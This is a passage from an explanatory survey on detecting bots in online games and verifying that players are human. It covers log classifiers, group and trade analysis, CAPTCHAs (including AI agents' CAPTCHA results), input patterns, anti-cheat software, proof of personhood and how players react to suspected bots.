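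Companies can also look for bots outside the logs. Blizzard's Warden searched players' computers for forbidden programs, but Glider's makers learned to hide their bot from it. *Identifying MMORPG Bots* examined network traffic from the MMO *Ragnarok Online* and found that the regularity of a player's commands helped separate bots from people. A strict version of its test flagged no humans in the study's data, and a looser version was designed to catch more of the bots. But Kang and colleagues report that most companies prefer server logs, because analysing them needs no extra software on the player's computer and does not slow the game. A bot's owner also cannot delete the log entries and can only change what the bot does.

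### Counting what an account does

The most common method is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Kang and colleagues built one from their 88 days of *Aion* logs in four steps:

1. They summarized each character's log as 114 numbers, such as hours played, experience points earned and time spent in parties.
2. They kept the 62 numbers that best separated the labelled bots from the labelled humans.
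3. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote "bot" or "human".
4. They tested the forest on characters left out of its training, and repeated this ten times with different characters.

Kang and colleagues measured how varied a character's social contacts are. They counted seven kinds of contact, including trades, whispers and friend requests, and calculated −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the character's contacts that are of each kind. The result is 0 for a character with only one kind of contact and 1.95 for one that divides its contacts equally among all seven. Bots averaged 0.43 and people 0.84.

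The forest classified 96.06% of the characters correctly, but calling every character human would have been correct for about 84.5% of them. Its recall, the share of bots it caught, was only 74%, so it missed about 2,000 of the 7,702 bots. Its precision, the share of flagged characters that were labelled as bots, was 95.6%.

Many studies combine precision and recall into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

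F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If every account a detector flags is a bot but it finds only 10% of the bots, its F1 is 0.18, although the ordinary average of precision and recall is 0.55. For Kang and colleagues' forest, F1 works out to 0.84. Their paper reports 0.929 because it uses a variant that gives precision nine times the weight of recall. That is reasonable for a company worried about banning innocent people, but it makes the detector look better when its score is compared with ordinary F1 scores.

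A single classifier has to cover people who play very differently. Somebody who only fights may resemble a bot more than somebody who explores. Chung, Park and colleagues (2013), in *A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles*, therefore grouped players with similar habits and trained a separate classifier for each group. With all 17 of their measures, accuracy rose from 94.3% for a single model to 96.2%. The gain was larger with only the 12 simplest measures, from 84.7% to 91.5%.

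Chung and colleagues studied *Yul-Hyul-Gang-Ho Online*, a Korean MMO that sold its players a bot as an item, so they could tell who was using one without a list of banned accounts. But because the bot was permitted, its users had no reason to hide it. Judging by the number of five-minute records, they were active for about 105 hours in the month, compared with 14 for the other players. A bot built to avoid a ban would probably be harder to find.

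### Self-similarity

Lee and colleagues looked for repetition itself, whatever the character was repeating. Their method divides a week of play into five-minute windows and counts how often each kind of event occurs in each window. It then compares each list of counts with a list in which every count is one. The comparison uses the cosine, which measures how similar the proportions in two lists are:

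cosine = sum of the counts / (√n × √(sum of the squared counts)),

where n is the number of kinds of event. If σ is the standard deviation of the cosines over all the windows, the account's self-similarity is

H = 1 − σ/2.

The following invented example has four windows and four kinds of event: kills, items picked up, rests and chat messages.

| Window | Bot's counts | Cosine | Person's counts | Cosine |
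|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 5, 0 | 0.833 | 10, 10, 5, 0 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 20, 20, 10, 0 | 0.833 | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 10, 10, 5, 0 | 0.833 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 10, 10, 4, 0 | 0.816 | 8, 0, 6, 0 | 0.700 |

In the first window, the counts add up to 25 and their squares to 225, so the cosine is 25/(2 × 15), or 0.833. The bot does twice as much in its second window, but in the same proportions, so the cosine is the same. The bot's cosines have a standard deviation of 0.007, which gives H = 0.996. The person's have a standard deviation of 0.183, which gives H = 0.908. The gap looks small because H cannot fall below 0.75, since numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

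The method can give a high self-similarity score to an account whose behaviour keeps changing. A window with six kills and nothing else has a cosine of 0.5, and so does a window with six chat messages and nothing else, so an account that alternated between the two would get a perfect score of 1. An account that does almost nothing can also score high. Lee and colleagues therefore added 13 other measures, including playing time and the number of trades.

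The results are areas under the curve, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher bot score than a randomly chosen human. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Game | Self-similarity alone | With the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Lineage* | 0.897 | 0.946 |
| *Aion* | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| *Blade & Soul* | 0.828 | 0.940 |

NCSoft used the system on live games and banned more than 15,000 bot users. Developing it for *Lineage* took a year, but adapting it to the other two games took only two months, because repetition means much the same thing in any MMO.

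A bot can avoid repeating itself, but only by doing things that earn less. Lee and colleagues found that the accounts with the highest self-similarity also tended to earn money most often. Measuring self-similarity works less well against people who play for several hours and then leave a bot running overnight, because over a whole week their own varied play hides the bot's repetition. Lee and colleagues accepted this weakness because they mainly wanted to catch gold farms, which do more damage.

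### Parties, trades and groups that move together

A gold farm's bots also have to cooperate, which leaves evidence that can't be seen in any single account's habits. Park and colleagues summarize an earlier study of parties in *Aion*, which found that bots tended to form parties of two that lasted unusually long. Simple rules based on this and on the points characters earned were right 95.92% of the time. In Kang and colleagues' data, people joined parties with about 18 times as many different characters as bots did. Bots' party partners were also more likely than people's to be characters they traded with.

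Trade is harder to disguise because the gold has to reach whoever sells it. Lee and colleagues mapped trades between characters as a network and found that banned accounts often formed a star, with many characters giving goods to one in the center. On one *Aion* server, the average gold farm had 83 bots and the largest had 590. Kang and colleagues found five characters that had received items through the game's mail more than 6,000 times.

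The trading network can also reveal bots that other measures miss. Lee and colleagues describe a new server where many bots played for less than ten hours a week, too little for self-similarity to work well. A *Lineage* bot normally had to play about 30 hours a week to pay for its subscription, but gold on the new server sold for at least ten times the usual price. These bots' trades still formed a star, with many accounts connected to a central one.

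Movement is a third kind of group evidence. *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced BotTRep, an NCSoft system that compares where characters were at each minute of the day. BotTRep learns which places players tend to visit one after another and treats those as close, even if they are far apart on the map, because players teleport between a village and a distant hunting ground. It then looks for groups of at least four characters whose movements through the day were nearly the same.

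NCSoft has used a cheaper version since late 2024, which Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) describe in *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs*. In tests on two games, 91% and 85% of the groups the system found met the company's own criteria for bots. The paper does not estimate how many bots the system missed. The full criteria are secret so that bot makers cannot use them, but one is whether the company has punished the accounts before, so past decisions can affect which new groups count as bots.

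The system's similarity threshold largely determines how many characters it groups. At the strictest threshold it grouped about 4% of the characters in one game, and at the loosest about 12%. Each threshold is a percentile of the distances between characters, so the system would group roughly as many characters even in a game with no bots, and a person still has to check the groups.

Trades provide one such check. Members of a farm often pass on their gold by buying a worthless item from another member at a high price. Kim and colleagues looked at groups that had made such purchases. In about 80% of these groups in one game, the account that received the most money had at least two buyers from its own group, compared with 1–2% of random groups from the same server. In the other game, the figures were 70–75% and 17–18%.

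### Reading actions in order

Counts don't record the order of events. A bot that repeatedly flies to a spot, fires and sits down may have the same totals as a person who did those things in no particular order. Xu, Luo and colleagues use this cycle as an example in *NGUARD+*, a paper on a bot detector for the game company NetEase's MMOs. In their example, the human player also opens the map on arrival and stops to chat.

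Tao, Xu and colleagues describe the original system in *NGUARD*. It has four main stages:

1. It gives each kind of event a list of numbers, so that events that often happen close together in time get similar lists.
2. A neural network learns to compress sequences of events and then reconstruct them. This needs no labels, so the network can learn from any player's log.
3. A second network starts from what the first one learned and trains on labelled bots and humans. It also uses the time between events, the number of repetitions and the character's level.
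4. The second network gives each new sequence a probability of coming from a bot, and NetEase's staff decide how high the probability must be before they act.

On the game's main quests, NGUARD reached a precision of 99.0% and a recall of 99.1%. A simple network that used only the number of times each event occurred reached 96.2% and 97.7%. Using the order of events therefore removed well over half of the remaining errors, but most of the evidence was in the counts.

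Świechowski and Ślęzak tested a similar idea outside MMOs, in the turn-based game *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, where each side commands up to four soldiers. For each of the last 250 states of a match, their network received maps of the soldiers and obstacles and running totals such as damage dealt and grenades used. It reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier method that used 20 summary figures per match. The running totals alone gave 0.88 and the maps alone 0.59, so the maps contributed little.

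Part of the improvement may come from the data, since the earlier method learned from 800 matches and the new one had more than 93,000. The score of 0.92 averages two F1 scores, one for recognizing bots and one for recognizing humans. The network's precision for humans was 87% and its recall 81%, which gives an F1 of 0.84, so its score for bots must have been almost perfect. A high score for bots was easy to get because both sides were bots in about 96% of the matches.

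The network's recall for humans was 81%, so it mislabeled 19% of the human players as bots. That error rate may not matter to a developer who wants to know how human a new computer opponent looks, but it is too high for any company to ban players based on the network's labels.

### Known bots and new ones

All the bots in *Tactical Troops* were the same program, the game's own AI. A network can do very well on such a test by learning that program's habits, so a high score is little evidence that it could detect a different bot program. A random test set does not reveal this problem, because its bots come from the same source as those in the training data.

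NGUARD, the system described by Tao and colleagues, has a trained classifier and also groups similar sequences of play without using labels. NetEase's staff inspected the groups and found that one consisted of bots to which the classifier had given low probabilities of being bots. The classifier would have missed the whole group, even though it was about 99% accurate on the kinds of bot it was trained to detect.

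NGUARD uses this disagreement to find new bots. If a small, tight group gets high probabilities, its members are probably known bots. Middling probabilities suggest a modified version of a known bot, and low ones suggest a new kind. Staff label the new groups, and the classifier trains on them. NetEase repeats the quick part of the training every month and the slow part every three months. Tao and colleagues found that performance fell rapidly without these updates.

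Grouping finds bots because many of them behave alike, so it would miss a bot that behaves unlike any other. It can also flag human players. Son and Kim (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*, grouped characters that had taken nearly the same time to reach each of their first 50 levels. They then asked the language model GPT-4o to compare the times within each group and remove any characters that did not fit. In one game, this reduced the number of flagged characters from about 92 a day to 50.

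The remaining characters were more likely to share login details, which suggests that the model mostly removed the right ones. But Son and Kim had no list of confirmed bots to check against, so they could not tell how many of the removed characters were bots after all.

### Who decides which accounts were bots

Most of these studies need a record of which accounts were bots, and many rely on the game company for it. Kang and colleagues used NCSoft's list of banned accounts. The company had people check every account on the list, so most of the bans were probably correct. The labels for human players are less reliable. According to Park and colleagues, NCSoft's staff examined the players who seemed doubtful, so any bot that never seemed doubtful was labeled as human.

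A classifier trained on such labels can learn to reproduce the old detector's decisions instead of recognizing bots. Suppose a game has 100 bots. Sixty play around the clock, and the company has banned them. The other forty play eight hours a day, and nobody has noticed them. Measured against the ban list, a classifier that flags only accounts that play around the clock would get an F1 of 1, although it finds only 60% of the bots. A classifier that flagged all 100 bots and no humans would get an F1 of 0.75, because the forty unnoticed bots would count as false positives, so a researcher who trusted the list would choose the worse classifier.

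Kang and colleagues knew the list was incomplete. They suggested that the supposed humans their forest flagged were bots the company had not caught, and that the bots it missed were people who used a bot only occasionally. They checked the first group week by week and found bots in it. Both explanations are plausible, but if researchers explained every error this way, no result could count against the detector.

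More than one result also depends on these labels. *Game bot detection using user behavioral characteristics*, the web page where the *Aion* data is available, lists later papers that used the data. If several methods agree on this data, that shows only that they match one company's decisions in one game in 2010.

Lee and colleagues tried to get better labels by having NCSoft's game masters, who can make themselves invisible, watch randomly chosen characters. At least two game masters judged each character separately, and the researchers kept only the cases where they agreed. This method avoids copying an old detector and includes bots that nobody had reported. But it also removes cases that experts found difficult, such as a very repetitive person or a very varied bot, so the test was easier than detecting bots in the real game.

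### What a small error rate costs

Even perfect labels would not make a detector safe to use on everybody. Suppose a game has a million accounts, and 20,000 of them (2%) are bots. A detector with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 19,000 of the bots and 9,800 of the 980,000 humans. If the company banned all 28,800 flagged accounts, 34% of the banned accounts would belong to humans.

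This is often hard to see in published results, because researchers balance their data. Tao and colleagues tested NGUARD on data with about as many bots as humans. It had 99.0% precision and 99.1% recall, which implies a false alarm rate of just under 1%. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would be about 68% in a game where 2% of players were bots.

If no more than 1% of bans are to hit humans, the detector in the example can wrongly flag only about 190 of the 980,000 human players, or one in 5,100. A test on a few hundred people is too small to measure a rate that low. Lee and colleagues had between 129 and 160 human players per game in their final tests, so a detector that wrongly flags one person in 200 could easily have flagged none of them.

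The mistakes also tend to fall on the same kinds of people. Park and colleagues found that their classifier confused bots with heavy players, who collect a lot and gain experience quickly. When they gave heavy players their own category, the number of people wrongly called bots fell from 881 to 327. Some of that gain may be artificial, because they defined the new category with measures that the classifier also used. Still, a person who plays ten hours a day is far more likely to be falsely accused than the average rate suggests, and is probably among the players who would lose most from a ban.

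### How companies act on a detection

The simplest protection against wrongful bans is a stricter threshold. Kim and colleagues could have grouped three times as many characters with a looser threshold, and their criteria would still have confirmed more than 80% of the groups. But NCSoft nearly always uses the strictest setting, because wrongful bans create more work than catching the additional bots is worth.

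Human review can remove most of the remaining mistakes. In the example of a million accounts, suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged bots and clear 95% of the flagged humans. The company would ban 17,100 bots and 490 people, so fewer than 3% of the bans would be wrong. But checking all 28,800 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take 4,800 hours. Reviewing whole groups is much quicker. NCSoft's reviewers see a chart with a row for each character and a colour for each place, and can dismiss a group in seconds if the rows do not match.

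Matching rows do not prove botting in every game. One of NCSoft's games has a built-in automatic mode in which a character hunts around one spot for hours, so several honest players may appear to stand in the same place all day. Reviewers of that game also compare login times and other evidence before confirming a bot.

Some companies also use evidence from outside the game. Lee and colleagues suggest banning only suspected accounts that share an internet address with other bots or have spent little money. This reduces mistakes, but a person who uses a bot and spends a lot is more likely to escape a ban, and a new player who has spent nothing and plays in an internet café has less protection.

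Companies also wait to gather more evidence before blocking accounts. NCSoft watches a suspected group over many sessions, because ordinary players sometimes travel together for an evening. In *Aion*, it gave accounts penalty points for abnormal behaviour and blocked them when the total became high enough. Waiting, like Jagex's delayed bans in *RuneScape*, gives the farm more time to earn, so NCSoft tries to find groups before they sell their gold.

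A banned player may complain or sue, and the company then has to explain its decision. The BotTRep paper points out that a company can lose such a case even when the account was a bot, if it cannot show why it thought so. A chart of four characters walking the same route all day is easier to explain to a customer than a probability from a neural network.

Software that ranks the reasons for a classifier's decisions offers only limited help. In Park and colleagues' study, one such method ranked daily playing time and the number of items gained per day highest. When the researchers removed both measures and retrained the classifier, its accuracy did not fall. Other measures evidently carried the same information, so telling a player they were banned because of their playing time would have been misleading.

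Appeals also improve the detector, because a classifier trained on corrected labels, such as NCSoft's for *Aion*, should repeat fewer of the old mistakes. But a wrongly flagged player who quits instead of appealing remains in the data as a bot.

### Bots that learn from people

Most of these methods were built to catch scripts, which repeat themselves and run in large numbers. A bot trained on recordings of people would repeat itself less and act in a more natural order. Self-similarity and NGUARD's classifier would probably be less likely to detect it, at least until the company had labelled examples of such bots.

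A farm using such bots would still have to play for long hours, concentrate on what sells and pool the gold. Copies of one trained bot might also resemble one another more than human players do, even if each looked human alone. Trades and group behaviour should therefore remain useful for detection longer than individual playing style.

A single player who uses a learned bot to win matches leaves much less evidence than a gold farm. The player has no gold to collect, perhaps automates only a few hours of play a week, and may make some of the moves personally. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) sets out a way to study this mix of human and bot play in a two-player game where one side may get varying amounts of help from a simulated bot. The method uses only the sequence of a player's successes and mistakes over time, including how quickly the player recovers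 after an error, and ignores the strategy behind each move. A person with help might recover too fast or make mistakes too evenly.

Detectors can also help people build better bots. Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest that a developer could keep improving a computer opponent until their detection network classifies it as human, then retrain the network and start again. They have honest developers in mind, but a bot maker could do the same with any public detector. A bot maker without access to a game company's detector has to learn from bans, which is slower and means losing an account each time.

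## Challenges, device checks and proof of identity

Examining play logs can take days or weeks, and a gold farm's bot earns money in the meantime. A company can also give the player a test, measure how they use the mouse and keyboard, inspect their computer, or ask for proof that a real person owns the account. These checks take seconds or minutes, and some can happen before the player's first match.

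### CAPTCHAs and questions during play

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or dragging a jigsaw piece into its gap. Websites often show one before a visitor creates an account. In an online game, one test at login achieves little because a player can pass it and then start a bot, as Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues point out in *Battle of Botcraft* (2009).

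Repeating the test during play would stop more bots, but it would interrupt everybody, and some people would fail. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), which covered 20 modern types. At that rate, someone who met ten puzzles in an evening would have an even chance of failing at least one.

Researchers therefore looked for less annoying tests. In *Preventing Bots from Playing Online Games*, Golle and Ducheneaut (2005) proposed building tests seamlessly into play and designed a device with buttons that a person would have to press. Gianvecchio and colleagues describe the idea of replacing the card faces in card games with CAPTCHA text, which players would have to solve to know their own hands.

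Those cards would no longer stop a bot. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, and four of the agents read the distorted text correctly every time. The table gives the three best agents' results across all ten kinds.

| Agent | Basic puzzles | Cluttered web page | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
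| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

In the last column, a correct answer counted only if the agent reached it through plausible actions, such as one continuous drag. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% of the same kinds of puzzle when only the answer mattered. How an agent solves a puzzle is therefore much better evidence than whether it succeeds. However, the main results cover only AI agents, so it is unclear how many people the same rules would reject. The advantage may also be brief. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites research in which an adaptive program recovered from each new defence within months.

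A bot's owner can also pay people to solve the puzzles. Porcelli reports that by 2010 this cost as little as $1 per thousand puzzles. At that price, solving one CAPTCHA an hour would cost the owner 2.4 cents a day, while the bot in the earlier farming example earned 60 cents a day after running costs.

When a game master questions a suspicious character and gets a sensible answer, the game master learns only that somebody was at the keyboard just then. Yan, in a paper on MMO bots, points out that some bots let their owner take control at any moment, so an owner who is nearby can answer.

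### Mouse and keyboard patterns

Gianvecchio and colleagues designed human observational proofs as a check that runs throughout a session without interrupting it. The method compares a player's input with the way people normally use a mouse and keyboard, rather than examining what the character does.

Researchers recorded 30 people playing *World of Warcraft* for a total of 55 hours, and ran the bot Glider for 40 hours in ten configurations. Glider's input was often faster and straighter than a person's.

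| Input | Glider | People |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses less than 0.1 seconds apart | 16.2% | 3.2% |
| Keys held for less than 0.12 seconds | 36.9% | 3.9% |
| Drags completed within 0.3 seconds | 100% | 56.6% |
| Mouse movements in a perfectly straight line | 81.7% | 14.1% |

If a player were equally likely to be a human or a bot, a judge who saw one mouse movement and called the player a bot if it was perfectly straight would be right about 84% of the time. Few single moves in a game are such strong evidence.

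In Gianvecchio and colleagues' system, a program on the player's computer sends each action to the server. A neural network there processes four actions at a time, using seven measurements of each, including duration, speed and straightness. It gives each group of four a score from 0 (human) to 1 (bot). After nine scores, the system labels the player a bot if most are above 0.75. This takes 36 actions, or about 40 seconds of active play.

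When the system used one score per verdict, its hit rate was 92.6% and its false alarm rate was 1.5%. When it used nine, the hit rate was 99.8%, and it did not mistake any of the 30 people for a bot.

The perfect record with human players probably understates the true rate of false alarms. Gianvecchio and colleagues chose nine scores because that was the smallest number that gave no false alarms in their data. With seven scores, 0.2% of the verdicts on people were wrong, and with eleven, 0.1%. Somebody who plays for two hours receives about 180 verdicts. If the true error rate with nine scores were 0.1% and the errors were independent, that player would have a one-in-six chance of at least one false alarm. The sample of 30 people is also small. A system that misjudges one player in 30 would have more than a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes in a sample of that size.

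Most of the 30 human players took part in a laboratory with low-level characters, and every bot in the main test was Glider. A smaller test used a different bot in *Diablo II*. Without retraining, the network detected 86.4% of that bot's play and flagged none of the five human players, although the researchers had adjusted the threshold to suit the new data. Different bots therefore seem to share some of the patterns. Gianvecchio and colleagues expected bot makers to imitate human input eventually, but thought this would take considerable time and effort.

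### Agents that operate phones

Touchscreens provide similar evidence. In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded touch and motion-sensor data from people of different ages and several AI agents using 21 phone apps, but concentrated on touch. The agents swiped in straight lines, and their taps lasted almost no time, while people's lasted between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds. Two standard classifiers, each using 24 measures of touch, distinguished the agents from people with about 98% and 99.5% accuracy.

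Zhu and colleagues then made the agents' touches more like a person's, which made detection harder, but how much harder depended on the method. In social-media apps, the accuracy of a rule based only on the time between actions fell from 88% to 53%, little better than guessing. The better classifier, which combined all the measures, fell only from 100% to 94.5% when the swipes changed. A company that checks for one suspicious behavior will therefore lose its ability to detect agents sooner than one that checks for many together.

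The results may not carry over to games. One agent typically waited 5 to 10 seconds between actions and another 50 to 80 seconds, far too long for a shooter. A bot made for one game can react much faster, so its timing would look different. Even 98% accuracy would be too low for automatic bans in a game where bots are rare.

### Anti-cheat programs

An anti-cheat program, such as Blizzard's Warden, searches the player's computer for cheating software and inevitably examines other things on it too. Gianvecchio and colleagues report that Warden also sent information back to Blizzard, and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, regarded it as spyware.

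Glider ran with administrator rights, which helped it avoid Warden. Since then, some game companies have given their own programs even deeper access. Riot Games introduced Vanguard in 2020 with its shooter *Valorant*. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts when the computer does. Players objected that a security flaw at that level could expose everything on their computers. Riot replied that cheats already operated there and that this part of Vanguard did not collect or send information about the computer. It also said players could uninstall Vanguard at any time, but they cannot play *Valorant* without it.

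Companies defend such access partly by pointing to the scale of cheating. *Embark Studios Addresses Cheaters* (Taylor-Hill, 2026) reports on a talk about cheating in the shooters *ARC Raiders* and *The Finals*, whose developer described itself as "up against an $8 billion industry". That figure presumably covers much more than bots.

Gianvecchio and colleagues also describe an approach that uses special hardware to compare the input from the mouse and keyboard with the input the game receives. If the game receives a click that the mouse did not send, software must have produced it. Such a click is strong evidence of a bot like Glider, but the check would not detect a person who moves the mouse as a program advises.

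### How proof of personhood works

Proof of personhood is a check on the account's owner rather than on the computer or the style of play. An issuer confirms that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody should be able to link a person's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer work together.

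A typical design meets both requirements by giving the player a different pseudonym in each game. The player's phone stores a secret number, s. To join game g, it calculates

pseudonym = H(s, g),

where H is a function that always gives the same result for the same input but is impractical to reverse. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that shows the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.

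If the player tries to open a second account in the same game, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the company can refuse the account. The company can also ban the pseudonym without learning the player's name. The phone produces a different pseudonym for another game, so two companies cannot use it to match their players.

Governments could issue such credentials, for example to everyone with a tax number. The largest private scheme is World, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Porcelli reports that it scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and, by its own count, has verified about 18 million people.

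Porcelli proposes using the digital wallets that European Union countries must offer their residents. An issuer would check the identity data in a person's wallet once and then give that person a limited number of anonymous tokens to use on websites. The issuer would sign the tokens without seeing them, so it could not recognize them later. The proposal suits websites better than games because the tokens contain no lasting pseudonym, so a banned player could return with another token.

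### What it offers games, and which have tried it

For a game company, the main attraction is that a farm could no longer replace a banned account simply by buying another. If each account needed its own credential and a ban applied to the pseudonym, a farm would need 1,000 people to run 1,000 bots, and another person after every ban. The system could also be more secure than South Korea's real-name checks, since a credential on a phone should be harder to steal than an identity number.

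Few games have tried proof of identity. In 2025 Razer, which makes gaming equipment, announced a login that players could verify with World's credential, and suggested that developers use it for "human-only" modes. PC Gamer's *Razer is collaborating on a gaming CAPTCHA to combat AI-powered bots* called this "essentially a CAPTCHA for games". Verified players receive a human badge. Razer says on its *Proof of Human* page that it does not guarantee the accuracy of World's checks.

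*TOKYO BEAST*, the first game due to use the login, opened on 9 June 2025. BlockchainGamer.biz's *TOKYO BEAST shuts down after 76 days* (2025) reports that it would close on 24 August because of high operating costs. That was too soon to show whether the checks kept bots out.

Mythical Games also announced that it will add World's credential to the login for its games, which include *NFL Rivals*, *FIFA Rivals* and *Pudgy Party*, according to Biometric Update's *World ID coming to blockchain gaming, dating age verification, more credentials*. It is unclear whether the feature has launched. Polkadot's *pallet-game*, a provisional tool for games that run on a blockchain, would limit each person to one entry in a draw or contest, however many accounts they had. None of these projects seems to have published figures on bots before and after the checks.

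Players may be willing to use such checks. According to Razer, a majority of surveyed players preferred games to use biometric technology to verify that people are human, including 75% of those who played more than ten hours a week. But Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, commissioned the survey, and it is much easier to agree with the idea in a survey than to travel to an Orb.

### Objections to proof of personhood

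The most immediate problem is that a popular game that required World's credential would shut out most of its players. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app was available in more than 150 countries by October 2026, but people still had to visit an Orb to prove that they were human. Razer listed only 22 countries for its login. A game could offer a separate mode for verified players, but if few joined, they would wait a long time for matches.

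Surveillance worries people even when the cryptography works. Adler and colleagues warn that people may speak less freely if they do not trust the system's privacy, and that issuers could gain too much power. A pseudonym also hides only part of a player's identity, because the game company may still have a network address, payment details and months of chat. Regulators have also resisted World's iris scans. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data in Spain.

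**Selling or lending** accounts would weaken the limit of one per person. Porcelli notes that people rented out credentials from Idena, which had verified people with tests everyone took at the same time. In the earlier farming example, an account that lasts 20 days makes a profit of $6, so the farm could pay up to $6 to use someone's credential without losing money. Many people might refuse, especially if a ban would keep them out of a game they liked, but someone who never plays would lose little from a ban.

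A credential also shows very little about what happens after login. In Porcelli's system, it proves that a person vouches for the software, but not that the person is "the one reading". The design deliberately lets people send programs to act for them, within their own quota of tokens. World is moving in a similar direction with tools that include verification for AI agents, as Singal (2026) describes in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. A bank may only need to know that an agent acts for a real customer, but an opponent in a game wants to know who is choosing the moves.

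### When a person plays a program's moves

In an informal experiment on Chess.com, *Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, five players each played three five-minute games, one of them against Maia, a program trained to predict human moves. The organizer copied every move between Maia and its opponents by hand, so checking that a person was present would not have shown that a person was choosing the moves.

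The players guessed correctly 73% of the time, which probably means 11 of 15 verdicts. Some of the best clues came from the way the organizer copied the program's moves. One player recognized Maia partly because it did not speed up when its time was running out, but the delay came from the organizer, who could not move any faster. In another game where a program chose the moves, the organizer's mouse slipped and they had to resign because of this human error.

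The organizer could have solved a CAPTCHA, answered a question in chat or shown a valid credential. The mouse movements were also human, since the organizer made them. An anti-cheat program might have found Maia on the same computer, but not on a phone beside it. The same applies to a player who cheats with a chess engine. A player who pastes a language model's replies into chat also passes for a person in every check of the device or account.

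Chess sites therefore have to compare a player's moves with an engine's choices. This works best when the player uses the engine all the time. In the earlier calculation, a judge needed about 92 moves to become 99% sure about an opponent who played like a bot on every move. If a person used the same program for a random tenth of their moves, the total variation distance (TV) would be a tenth as large and the judge would need about 100 times as many moves, or roughly 9,200 (230 games of forty moves each). A judge who could identify the positions where people most want help would need fewer moves.

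Poker sites have the same problem with programs that advise a player during a hand. Good poker strategy often means choosing at random between two actions, so a single decision that matches the program's advice is weak evidence of cheating. The site can check thousands of hands, including cards that opponents never see, but by then the other players may have lost a lot of money.

Organizers of important online chess tournaments often require players to share their screens and use cameras so that officials can watch them during the game. This gives better evidence of who is choosing the moves, but it requires far more staff, and most people would not accept so little privacy for a casual match.

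## What uncertainty about other players does to people

Few casual matches have officials or cameras, so players usually have some doubt about whether their opponents are human. Bots can change a match by playing differently from people. Believing that an opponent is a bot can also change how someone feels and acts, even if the opponent is human. People also seem to treat a partner who might be a bot differently from one they know is a bot.

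Ordinary comparisons between human and computer players don't separate the effect of the bot's behaviour from the effect of believing it is a bot. *Gender Differences in Emotional Responses to Cooperative and Competitive Game Play* reports that players with a computer teammate felt less in control, less cheerful and less connected to others. More than one complained that the computer "made stupid choices that I felt I could not affect". Those choices may have caused the difference, but so may knowing that the teammate was a computer. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers have to keep the other player the same and change only what they tell people about it.

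### When only the label changes

*Game AI Not Fun?* covers 20 experiments in which people believed they were playing a human in one condition and a computer in the other, and combines the results of nine. On measures of motivation and emotional response, people who believed their opponent was human scored 0.63 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who believes the opponent is human has about a 67% chance of scoring above one who believes it is a computer. At the low end of the 95% confidence interval, 0.31, the chance would be 59%.

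In six of the nine experiments, people faced the same kind of opponent whatever they believed (a computer in five, a person in one). In the other three, they actually faced a human in one condition and a computer in the other, so differences in how the opponents played may have added to the effect. The review covers only experiments in which players had a definite belief about their opponent, so it does not measure the effect of doubt.

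Players' beliefs about who controls a character can also affect them physically. In an experiment by Lim and Reeves, described by Hudson and Cairns (2014) in *Interrogating social presence in games with experiential vignettes*, players showed greater physical arousal during otherwise identical interactions when they assumed that a person controlled the other character.

Hudson and Cairns had 25 people each play a cooperative version of *Tetris* for five minutes with the same human partner, who tried to play consistently. Eight sat in the same room as the partner, eight knew their partner was a person somewhere else, and nine believed their partner was a bot. On a teamwork questionnaire scored from 10 to 50, those who believed they were playing with a bot averaged 26.2 and reported less empathy than those who knew they had a remote human partner, who averaged 35.5. Only two of the nine felt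 they had communicated through their moves, compared with five of the eight with a remote human partner.

The teamwork result is large, but Hudson and Cairns wrote the questionnaire for this experiment and had not validated it. Some of its statements were about the teammate's effort, and a player might disagree with these simply because a bot cannot make an effort, even if they felt just as involved in the game.

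Immersion, the sense of being absorbed in the game, did not differ significantly between the groups. Earlier work by the same research group found that people became more immersed in a competitive game when they believed their opponent was human, so this belief may matter less when players cooperate. But the *Tetris* result is weak evidence of no effect. Immersion averaged 84.3 with the supposed bot and 88.9 with the distant human, a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations, which is close to the average effect in *Game AI Not Fun?*. Groups of eight or nine are too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

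The evidence on aggression is less direct. *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression* reports that a violent game raised aggression more than a neutral one, both online and offline, and that playing online did not make the effect particularly strong. Players were not told different things about the same opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether people behave more aggressively toward an opponent they think is a bot.

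### When players care who is human

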